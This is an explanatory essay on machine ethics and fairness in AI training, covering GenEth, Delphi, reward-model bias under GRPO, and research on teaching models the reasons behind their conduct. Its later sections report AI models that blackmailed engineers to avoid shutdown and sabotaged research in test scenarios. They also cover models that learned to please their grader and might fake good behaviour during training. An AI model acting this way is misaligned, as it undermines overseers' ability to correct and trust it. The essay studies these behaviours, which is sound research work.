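Anderson and Anderson tested principles for driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent, matched the program's. However, 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, and one ethicist worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program. Most of the disagreement concerned patients who refuse treatment, where respect for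 autonomy conflicts with the patient's health.

Because the driving principle is readable, anyone can look for mistakes in it, whereas a tester of an opaque network would have to think of a situation that exposes the mistake. One clause ranks an action above another if it is better by at least 1 at staying in lane, and a second clause does the same for preventing imminent harm. If the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, the first clause ranks taking control to hold the lane higher and the second ranks leaving the driver alone higher, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six training cases set lane-keeping against anyone's safety, so nothing in the examples excluded this result. Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the principle, and a case like this one probably would.

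In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object to any use of ethicists' intuitions as data. Irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and they see little evidence that professional ethicists do better. Anderson and Anderson would not let machines decide matters on which ethicists disagree, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice.

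They also argue that the method cannot protect an individual from a crowd. A company might have an innocent manager jailed because this would benefit 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the wrong to the manager must count as more than 10,000 to prevent this. With a single shareholder, it would only need to count as 2. This arithmetic assumes that the program adds up scores. GenEth's clauses set minimum levels instead, and one of them could protect the manager however many people would benefit. But the program would include such a clause only if an ethicist supplied cases that required it.

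### Delphi and its critics

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, used far more than six driving cases to train Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on situations described in ordinary English. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million judgements. The bank combines several earlier collections, including short stories about moral choices, everyday social norms and examples of biased language, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026). Templates turned all this material into questions and answers.

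Jiang and colleagues reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that human judges accepted 92.1 per cent of Delphi's answers to test questions. GPT-3, a much larger language model without this moral training, scored 52.3 per cent when given no solved examples. Among the test statements listed in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 Per Cent of Moral Dilemmas*, both models correctly rejected "It's not ok to not want a divorce", but only Delphi responded correctly to statements about being rude to others and about feeling hurt when your children forget you.

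The test questions came from the same collections as the training examples, so the score mainly measures how well Delphi handles cases like those it has seen. The collections also omit many hard cases. One collection, a set of moral scenarios called ETHICS, excludes items on which annotators disagreed, and its compilers sometimes required four out of five annotators to give the same answer. A system can score well on such a test without having learned anything about questions that divide people.

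The team put Delphi online for anyone to question, and members of the public soon found other weaknesses. Adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make Delphi approve of something it had condemned, even genocide. Classifiers trained on such collections commonly have similar problems. They can be almost perfect on the original descriptions but close to guessing after someone changes a few words in a way that changes the right answer. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, suggest one reason why recognising patterns in descriptions might not be enough. Moral concepts such as blame depend on what someone intended and could foresee, and two sentences can share most of their words while describing very different intentions.

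Delphi also reproduced prejudice. Its mode for comparing two situations rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. The team removed this mode and strengthened the filters against racist and sexist statements. Jiang and colleagues had also devised a more systematic test, which combines 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, including "women" and "poor people", to make 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". A system fails whenever it denies someone the right. Alizadeh and colleagues note that training on the Norm Bank does not eliminate such failures, although it includes examples of social bias meant to reduce them.

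Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a more basic criticism, arguing that an average of many people's opinions has no moral authority. If 60 per cent of annotators approve of something and 40 per cent object, labelling it "acceptable" presents the majority's view as a moral fact. Most of Delphi's annotators were also American crowdworkers, so the majority view came from a narrow group.

Delphi's makers replied that the system describes people's judgements and that nobody should use it for moral advice. In the 2025 version of their paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they present Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledge its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They defend the method by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethicists could begin with the considered judgements of competent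 people and look for principles that explain them. They also test a hybrid system that adds top-down moral constraints to Delphi's judgements.

The reply answers Talat and colleagues as long as people treat Delphi's outputs as survey results. It works less well for the other uses the paper proposes, such as building Delphi into a larger AI system. If another program changes its behaviour because Delphi predicts disapproval, the average American annotator's opinion is serving as a rule. The appeal to Rawls is also only partly convincing, because Rawls wanted judgements made carefully and under good conditions, whereas much of Delphi's data consists of quick answers to one-line descriptions.

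### Can a machine handle the flexible meaning of moral words?

People use words like "harm" and "autonomy" flexibly, and Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every standard way of building a moral machine handles this flexibility badly. If programmers give each word one strict meaning, the machine will sometimes do things that hardly anyone would accept, such as telling a murderer the truth about where the victims are. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem because people disagree about what the exceptions are.

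If programmers instead let the machine choose between meanings, it may pick one that excuses something terrible. People do this too; for example, someone might watch an enemy drown and reason that failing to help isn't killing. The remaining option is for the machine to learn meanings from human behaviour, but then it will learn people's vices as well as their virtues. Arvan's example is a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal language in less than a day.

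Arvan applies the argument to GenEth by imagining two families of close friends driving side by side. A distracted driver is about to hit the first family's car from behind, which could cause a pile-up and kill six people. GenEth could prevent this by steering into the second family's car, killing three children. Arvan expects GenEth to do so, since its principle gives no weight to friendship or to the distracted driver's negligence. If programmers let it reinterpret "harm" to allow for negligence, it might start choosing distracted drivers as targets.

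Arvan rightly argues that scoring such systems requires looking at how bad their mistakes are. An 88 per cent match with ethicists measures only how often a machine disagrees with them. Even a system that matches human judgement 99 per cent of the time is unacceptable if the other 1 per cent includes atrocities. For a bank that handles 100,000 applications, a 1 per cent error rate could mean a thousand regrettable mistakes spread over borderline cases, or it could mean discrimination, with a thousand excellent applicants from one district refused.

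The argument is less persuasive as a case against learning. Arvan relies heavily on people's disagreement about what moral words mean, but loan officers also have to decide what "qualified" means without a consensus, and nobody concludes that they cannot be fair. Language models have also weakened the third objection. They learn what "harm" means from a wide range of uses, which gives them much of the flexibility that GenEth lacks, and today's assistants seldom talk like Microsoft's chatbot. But Arvan's worry that nobody can predict how a system will apply a meaning it has learned still holds for them, because a system that has used a word sensibly in many ordinary cases can still use it strangely in an unusual one.

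Arvan thinks people use an ability to imagine different pasts and futures when they negotiate the meanings of moral terms, and proposes giving machines the same ability. The idea is attractive and close to Kripke's picture of a community whose members correct each other, but the evidence for it comes from human psychology, and it would need testing in a machine.

### Drawing judgements out of language models

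Delphi's makers took GPT-3's poor score as evidence that language models need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that a model has already learned a lot about morality from its training text and mainly needs help expressing it. They used four small or medium-sized open models that had been trained to predict text but not post-trained, and gave them no human labels.

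Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of true-or-false labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. For statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", it tries to maximise

sum of log P(each label | its statement and all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The penalty applies when labels contradict each other, for example when one ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. The procedure starts with a few random labels, proposes a new or changed one, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the total score rises. Occasionally it keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The model can then train on its own final labels.

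On 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, the labels from each of the four models matched the human labels at least 81 per cent of the time. The models did better than their chatbot versions, even when those had many solved examples in the prompt, and at least as well as models trained on human labels. On the ETHICS scenarios, the results varied with the type of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested, agreement rose from 65 to 86 per cent on everyday morality and from about 58 to 80 per cent on questions of justice and duty. It rose only from 52 to 60 per cent on the utilitarianism questions, which involve comparing how pleasant two experiences are.

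The team also ran the human-rights test from the Delphi project. The original models denied someone a right in 12.0 per cent of the statements and the chatbot versions in 9.9 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the coherent labels. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Some of these failures may reflect real conditions rather than prejudice, since a model could label "poor people have the right to own property" false because of how some countries treat the poor. Failures were much less common when the statement said that people *should* have the right.

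These results make Delphi's 1.7 million labels look less necessary, but the models still learned from people, because their training text is full of human moral judgements. Success is also measured by agreement with human annotators, including the Norm Bank annotators whose authority Talat and colleagues questioned. Coherence alone is not enough to identify the right rule, since a consistent bigot's judgements are coherent too. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the method seems to work only when a concept already stands out clearly in the model. A bank could therefore use the method to find out how a language model understands "fair", but would need some other reason to trust that understanding.

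### Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict

A bad rule can produce a correct verdict, as the five loan decisions show, so it would help to examine the reasons too. *MoReBench* (2025) examines stated reasoning, the reasons a language model writes out before or with its answer. In some of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made out of kindness. In others, the AI system itself must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

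The project recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 scoring criteria, with at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion covers a single point, such as whether the reasoning mentions a particular person's interests, and has a weight from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria. Another language model then checked each piece of reasoning against the criteria. In a trial on 100 dilemmas, it agreed fairly well with human graders, scoring 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in its worst category.

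The criteria do not require a particular verdict. To check this, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same on average (0.53 and 0.55). This is an advantage over Delphi's test, where an answer counts as right only if human judges accept it.

Across 14 models from 2025, the reasoning satisfied these shares of the criteria on average:

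| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying what matters | 52.7% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice but much weaker at explaining how to balance conflicting considerations. On balancing, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9 per cent of the criteria and the best model, a version of Qwen3, satisfied 65.1 per cent. For example, when asked about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on the tutor with worse results in their next tournament. Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests did not predict how well a model would do. Today's models may well score higher, but these results suggest that their being better at mathematics is not enough reason to assume so.

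Some of the differences come from how much each model writes. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they spell out steps that larger models skip, and correcting for length reversed much of this pattern. For several companies' models, the graders also saw only a summary of the reasoning. Even a complete record is limited evidence of fairness, because a language model at the bank could write a balanced discussion of every application and still refuse more people from the South.

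## Does trial and error under rewards make a system fairer?

After training a language model on examples, developers usually train it further by trial and error, rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. In a 2026 experiment, Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training of this kind made a small language model more helpful but also widened the differences between its answers to different groups. The four remedies they tried slowed the widening but did not prevent it.

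### From scores to behaviour

Suppose the bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and a customer asks how to save for a deposit on a house. One round of a common form of reward training, known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has four steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to the question. Demir and colleagues used 16.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score.
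3. The procedure subtracts the average score from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
4. It adjusts the language model's parameters so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the third step gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The fourth answer gets the strongest push upward, so over many rounds and questions the model learns to write more answers like it. Developers usually add a small penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that raising the score doesn't weaken the model's other abilities.

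The reward model's own training adjusts its scores until they predict people's choices between two answers to the same question, using

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If two answers to the same question score 2 and 1, the scores predict that about 73 per cent of people will prefer the first, and scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores for different questions may be on different scales.

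### How a reward model's bias gets into the language model

Now suppose two customers ask the bank's question, and one mentions being a woman and the other a man. The reward model might add half a point to every answer written for the man. This would not affect training, because the average score of his answers would also rise by half a point, and the third step would subtract the extra half point.

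But the reward model might score a reassuring answer above a detailed one for the woman, and the reverse for the man. Training would then make reassuring answers more likely for women and detailed answers more likely for men. It would never correct this, because no step compares the two customers' answers.

Demir and colleagues looked for both effects in Skywork, an openly available reward model, by scoring identical answers under prompts that differed only in race or sex. The same answer scored about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman. The answer scored higher with the white person in 69 per cent of comparisons and with the man in 74 per cent.

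GRPO cancels a constant preference of this kind, though it would still matter if the bank used the reward model to compare customers with one another. The harm comes from a smaller bonus for answers that match the group in the prompt. Answers that the language model had written for white users gained 0.33 points under the white prompt, while answers written for Black users gained only 0.15. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is the matching bonus for race. The matching bonus for sex was about 0.15 points. GRPO doesn't cancel these bonuses, so it rewards the language model for tailoring answers to the group.

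### What reward training did to a small model

Demir and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained to predict ordinary text. Before any reward training, they taught it to answer questions using 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person. Its original training text was full of people, but this stage added nothing about them. The resulting model treated the groups almost alike and was not very helpful.

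The reward training used the 2,582 matched pairs of prompts described earlier. One language model wrote the pairs and another labelled them. In 1,737 pairs, the answer should stay the same, as when a Black user and a white user ask for cooking instructions. In 379, it should differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, either approach is reasonable, as when someone asks for advice before a blind date. The main experiment used only pairs where the answer should stay the same and ran for 1,000 training steps.

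Ordinary GRPO raised the reward model's scores on new questions that involved no people. It also produced the largest gap between groups in a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three other language models graded the open-ended answers on whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability of the user would have been the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented unnecessarily on the user's group. Ordinary GRPO scored worst on all four criteria. The graders agreed only moderately beyond chance, though averaging over thousands of answers reduces that noise.

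BBQ, a popular multiple-choice test of stereotyping, did not detect any of this. On BBQ, the model with ordinary reward training looked less biased than it had before that training.

Such a test can miss differences in the advice people get. A white person and a Black person each asked a partly corrected version of the model how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model told both that race makes no difference. But it advised only the white user to collect an employer's matching pension contributions and pay off high-interest debt, and it directed only the Black user to churches and mentors. A bank that compared approval rates would not notice that its Black customers were getting worse financial advice.

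### Comparing both groups' answers under the same prompt

The four remedies all connect the two prompts in a pair, which ordinary GRPO treats separately:

| Remedy | What it does | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Penalises differences in next-word probabilities under the two prompts | Answers begin alike, then drift apart |
| Reward symmetrisation | Scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on the user's group |
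| Reward expectation matching | Penalises a difference between the two prompts' average scores | Advice and framing still differ by group |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Compares average scores under the same prompt | Mostly stray comments and disclaimers |

Averaging can favor answers with uneven scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Comparing the two prompts' average scores directly can also be misleading, because the scores may be on different scales.

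The last remedy avoids the problem of scale by asking how well the man's answers would have scored if the model had given them to the woman. A simple program rewords them, changing "he" to "she" and leaving the rest alone. (For race it swaps "Black" and "white", with exceptions for phrases such as "Black Friday".) Under the woman's prompt,

gap 1 = average score of her answers − average score of his answers, reworded for her

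and under the man's prompt,

gap 2 = average score of his answers − average score of her answers, reworded for him

Training then tries to reduce

½ × (gap 1)² + ½ × (gap 2)²

while still raising the ordinary reward. Suppose her answers average 4.0 under her prompt and his reworded answers average 4.6, so gap 1 is −0.6. Suppose also that the reward model adds half a point to everything under the man's prompt. His answers then average 5.1 there and hers 4.5, so gap 2 is 0.6. Subtracting her 4.0 from his 5.1 would have given a gap of 1.1, but almost half of that comes from the scale and has nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

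This remedy earned the best marks for open-ended answers, and all four remedies kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But every trained model treated people less equally than the model did before reward training. A stronger version of the penalty shrank the gap in yes-or-no decisions but also lowered the reward and the graders' marks.

The results were weaker when Demir and colleagues mixed in prompts where the answer should differ between groups and prompts that weren't about people. This mix is closer to how a developer would train a real assistant. The two remedies tried in this setting still improved the open-ended answers, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as it did without them. On questions that require treating groups differently, the transformed method also got fewer answers right than ordinary training did.

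The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and two comparisons between groups, so it doesn't show how much a large commercial assistant would change. But the mechanism should apply to any reward model that ranks answers differently for different groups. The remedy's rewording program recognises words such as "she" and "Black" but not names or addresses, so it would not correct differences in how the model answers the bank's customers from a poor district.

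### Putting fairness conditions on the reward model

If the reward model is the source of the problem, developers could correct it before using it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, treat each human choice between two answers as a yes-or-no test of whether the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the reward model to minimise

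prediction error + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap)

where λ is an adjustable multiplier like the one engineers use to constrain a loan classifier. In the simplest version, the gap is the difference between groups in the average probability that the reward model assigns to people's actual choices. Another version compares only people who share a permitted trait, such as age. Choi and colleagues call that version counterfactual fairness, but it is less demanding than the standard of that name described earlier, since it doesn't ask how the system would have treated the same person as a member of another group.

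They prove that, with high probability, the reward model's gap will exceed the allowed one by no more than a certain slack. The slack shrinks with more rounds of training and with more data from the smallest group. They also offer a proof that fairness carries over to the language model:

gap of model trained with the fair reward ≤ gap of model trained with the ordinary reward + slack

This bound is a weak guarantee, because if ordinary training produced a very unfair model, the new one could be just as unfair. A second bound limits how much reward training can widen a gap, but it is loose. The gap can grow by up to √(2D), where D measures how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started. Even a small movement of D = 0.02 allows an increase of up to 20 percentage points.

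The proof of the first bound also relies on the doubtful assumption that a smaller gap in the reward model always leads to a smaller gap in the language model. Suppose the people who supplied the preferences liked reassuring answers for women and detailed ones for men. A reward model could predict both preferences equally well, and so pass the fairness condition, while still training the language model to answer men and women differently. Demir and colleagues' matched prompts address this problem.

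The results are encouraging but aren't very direct evidence of the carry-over. Choi and colleagues used three small language models to train reward models on preferences from people whose backgrounds were recorded. In one test, the reward model picked answers to BBQ questions that give too little information to tell who did something. The best version reduced a measure of stereotyping from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2, with almost no change in accuracy, and by about a quarter to a third for the other two models.

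In another test, each language model wrote ten responses and the reward model chose one. With the version that worked best for each language model, toxicity fell to 19 per cent of its usual level for Gemma-2, but only to about 91 or 92 per cent for the others. In both tests the reward model selected among answers, so the language model did not have to learn from the rewards. A bank could use the method this way to filter its assistant's answers without retraining the assistant.

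### Can rewards teach ethics?

Some philosophers see trial and error as the most promising way to teach machines ethics. Kaas argues in *Raising Ethical Machines* that every top-down approach is fundamentally limited because it depends on stated rules. Reinforcement learning, Kaas argues, avoids these limits. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) classifies training from human feedback as fully bottom-up, since the system infers moral preferences from what people do without anyone specifying a moral framework.

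Kaas (2022) is right that nobody could write down everything that makes financial advice fair. But in Demir and colleagues' experiment, the system also picked up a preference that nobody had stated and few people would defend. A top-down decision about which questions deserve the same answer for everyone reduced that preference, so the result is better evidence for a hybrid approach than for learning from rewards alone. In *Implementing machine ethics*, Kaas also acknowledges that machines lack people's normative commitments, and warns against moral complacency.

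In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent learns from rewards when moral norms conflict. They built 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push one person onto the track to save the five.

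The designer ranks the norms. If "do not personally harm anyone" comes above "minimise deaths", the agent's score is

(200 × avoiding personal harm + 1 × minimising deaths) / 201

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The weight of 200 ensures that even a one-point improvement out of 100 on the first norm counts for more than perfect performance on the second. Reversing the ranking changes which action is best:

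| Action | Personal harm ranked first | Deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (five die) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch (three die) | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person (one dies) | 0.004 | 0.796 |

With personal harm ranked first, saving two lives by flipping the switch adds only 0.002 to the score.

Agents rewarded only for reaching a destination quickly and staying unharmed scored lower than an agent that acted at random in 12 of the 14 scenarios for which Rosen and colleagues list results. In a scenario where the agent could also sacrifice itself, they scored 0.192, compared with 0.955 for the random agent. Agents did best when the designers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each moral violation, scoring 0.996 in that scenario and coming first in all 14. A method that set a limit on moral penalties and enforced it with an adjustable multiplier scored below the random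 agent in 13 scenarios, so stating a constraint does not guarantee that training will satisfy it.

The designers put the ranking of norms into the reward and then tested the agents against the same ranking, so the successful agents did not work out for themselves which norm matters more. A bank that trains a system this way still has to make that moral decision, and a strict ranking could be a poor way to express it. If equal treatment of two groups ranked strictly above avoiding loans that people cannot repay, the system would approve any number of such loans to close the last percentage point of the gap between the groups.

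### Learning to please the grader

Even a reward that expresses exactly what the designers want does not determine what the model learns from it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study models that learn to aim at the judgement of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

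Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, in which a system earns a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points. The program was reward-hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking while behaving exactly as its designers wanted. For example, it might consider cheating on a programming test, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly.

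When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can give the same answers and get the same rewards, so training cannot favour the well-intentioned one. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about its grader. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

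The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reward training. At an earlier stage, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finishing broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy. At a late stage, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leaders, the results changed comparatively little over training.

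These versions had no safety training, unlike the o3 that the public used. The effect may also depend on how a developer trains a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect during a training course, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reward training, and did not find it.

None of this work measured fairness, and Demir and colleagues' result doesn't depend on reward-seeking. A model with no representation of its grader can still learn the grader's preference for tailored answers, because those answers score higher. Reward-seeking would create a different problem for the bank. Even if the bank corrected its reward model to reward equal treatment perfectly, a reward-seeking assistant would treat customers equally wherever it predicted that a grader was checking, including in the bank's own tests, but its behaviour elsewhere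 would be uncertain. More rewards for fairness might only make it better at identifying what the grader checks.

### Why the habit might spread

Varied training is the usual remedy for a system that has learned too narrow a rule, but it may encourage reward-seeking. If a model is trained on ten kinds of task in equal amounts, a trick that works only for loan applications earns rewards in a tenth of its training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn them in all of it. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. If real models behave the same way, the variety that would help the bank carry fair behaviour over to new cases could also favour a model that is fair only to satisfy its grader.

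Researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations have since developed a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents the framework as a way to test them against measurements. In principle, developers could also use it to study unequal treatment, for instance by measuring how strongly a reward model's bonus for tailored answers pushes a language model toward giving them. The framework doesn't establish that any particular model is unfair.

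A model might also reason about what training will do to it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. OpenAI warns that future models may be more aware of their situation, which could let them fake good behaviour during training, and notes that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some safety tests. A prejudiced model that reasoned this way could give fair answers during training and keep its prejudice.

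There is also evidence that rewards can improve behaviour beyond the cases they cover. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved results on several broader tests of good conduct. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model, which also became harder to push into bad behaviour by telling it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two other models, perhaps because the training scenarios were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

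## Does it help to teach the reasons behind the conduct?

A reward doesn't show why one answer beat another, so a model can easily learn the wrong lesson from it. Developers can instead write down how a model should behave and why, and use that document in training. In experiments published in 2026, models that learned reasons as well as examples behaved much better in unfamiliar situations than models that learned from examples alone. But those experiments tested for blackmail and sabotage, not fairness, and in a later experiment a small number of conflicting examples undid the effect.

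### How a document can shape a system that doesn't execute instructions

Suppose a bank's directors write, "Don't count an address against an applicant, because where people live in this city depends on whom lenders refused fifty years ago." A programmer could turn the instruction into code, but the reason wouldn't change what the program does. A language model can learn from both, since both are text. Training on the sentence, unlike pasting it into a prompt, changes the model's parameters.

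Developers can teach a model the reasons in a policy document by training it on texts about the document. They have a language model write essays, reports and stories that discuss the policy, then train their own model to predict these texts. The model becomes more likely, for example, to continue "the bank disregards addresses because" with something about past lending. Developers can also revise sample answers until they fit the document and train on the revised versions, or have a grader score answers against the document and reward those that score highly.

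In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a training method called Constitutional AI. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a principle from a short list, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. The new model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices, instead of human judgements about which answers were harmful, to train a reward model, which scored answers. The principles were mostly brief instructions, some of them to avoid racist and sexist answers, with little explanation of the reasons.

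OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, also trains the model on reasoning about the rules. Developers first give the model the relevant safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning about the policy before answering. They keep the examples that a grader approves, delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy when it isn't in the prompt. They then train the model further by trial and error, using a grader that has access to the policy.

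### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the Claude models' behavior mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the scenarios the model worked on its own with tools such as email.

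The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. As a first remedy, they had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar temptations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

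Next they produced new transcripts with an extra instruction encouraging the model to think about its ethical obligations, which they removed before training. Again they kept only transcripts in which the model resisted. The answers now more often discussed why the tempting option was wrong. In one, the model explains that altering performance figures would falsify records, and decides to object openly that the comparison is unfair. Training on the best set of these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3 per cent.

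The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because the results were similar when several of the sets contained 8,000 transcripts each. But the most successful instruction also told the model to follow established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so the transcripts may have taught deference as well as reasons. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two.

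Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect 20 or 25 per cent of the network without staff approval, instead of 10. The model declines to name a figure. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only small, reversible steps. Training on 3 million tokens (words or word-fragments) of such advice reduced misconduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts, which had brought it down to about 1 per cent.

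The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing each example, Claude reread the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

### Why a better test score can mislead

Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehavior on the test but did not improve results on an automated audit of a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

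The same examples fit both "never blackmail the engineer who plans to replace you" and "never use unethical means to reach a goal", so a model trained on them may learn only the narrower rule. Frequent blackmail before training suggested a broader fault, but a low rate afterwards might mean only that the model had learned to handle blackmail scenarios. A bank would have the same problem if it trained its assistant on paired applications with different names until the gap disappeared. The assistant would then pass a paired test for names, but the bank still would not know how it treats people from the poor district.

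The advice transcripts give better evidence of a general improvement because they look so unlike the tests. The model trained on them also scored best overall on misconduct in an older version of the audit, ahead of models trained on far more temptation transcripts.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on texts about Anthropic's constitution. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted and revised documents of each subtype, some of them critical of the constitution. The models learned the constitution's contents better from these texts than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. This may be because models learn facts mostly from documents and learn how to use those facts from conversations.

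The team added fictional stories because Claude Sonnet 4 had behaved worse in the research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI some other name. The team suspects that the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on people. Stories that show AIs behaving well and explain their reasons might change how the model predicts an AI will act. Although none of the stories was written to target blackmail, a large collection of documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

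The improvement lasted through later reward training. As their blackmail rate fell, the models also got better at answering open questions about values, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite a text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

### The same examples, two different values

An explanation can also determine which of several rules a model learns from its examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using cheese preferences. They wrote two model specifications that explained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one favoured cheap, widely available things and the other favoured American things. They trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about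 the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese.

The first copy went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. This is encouraging for the bank whose five example decisions fitted both a rule about income and a rule about districts. Documents explaining that the loan officer cares about the size of the loan relative to income might lead a model to the right rule, even if the bank never thought to include a solvent applicant from the South in its examples.

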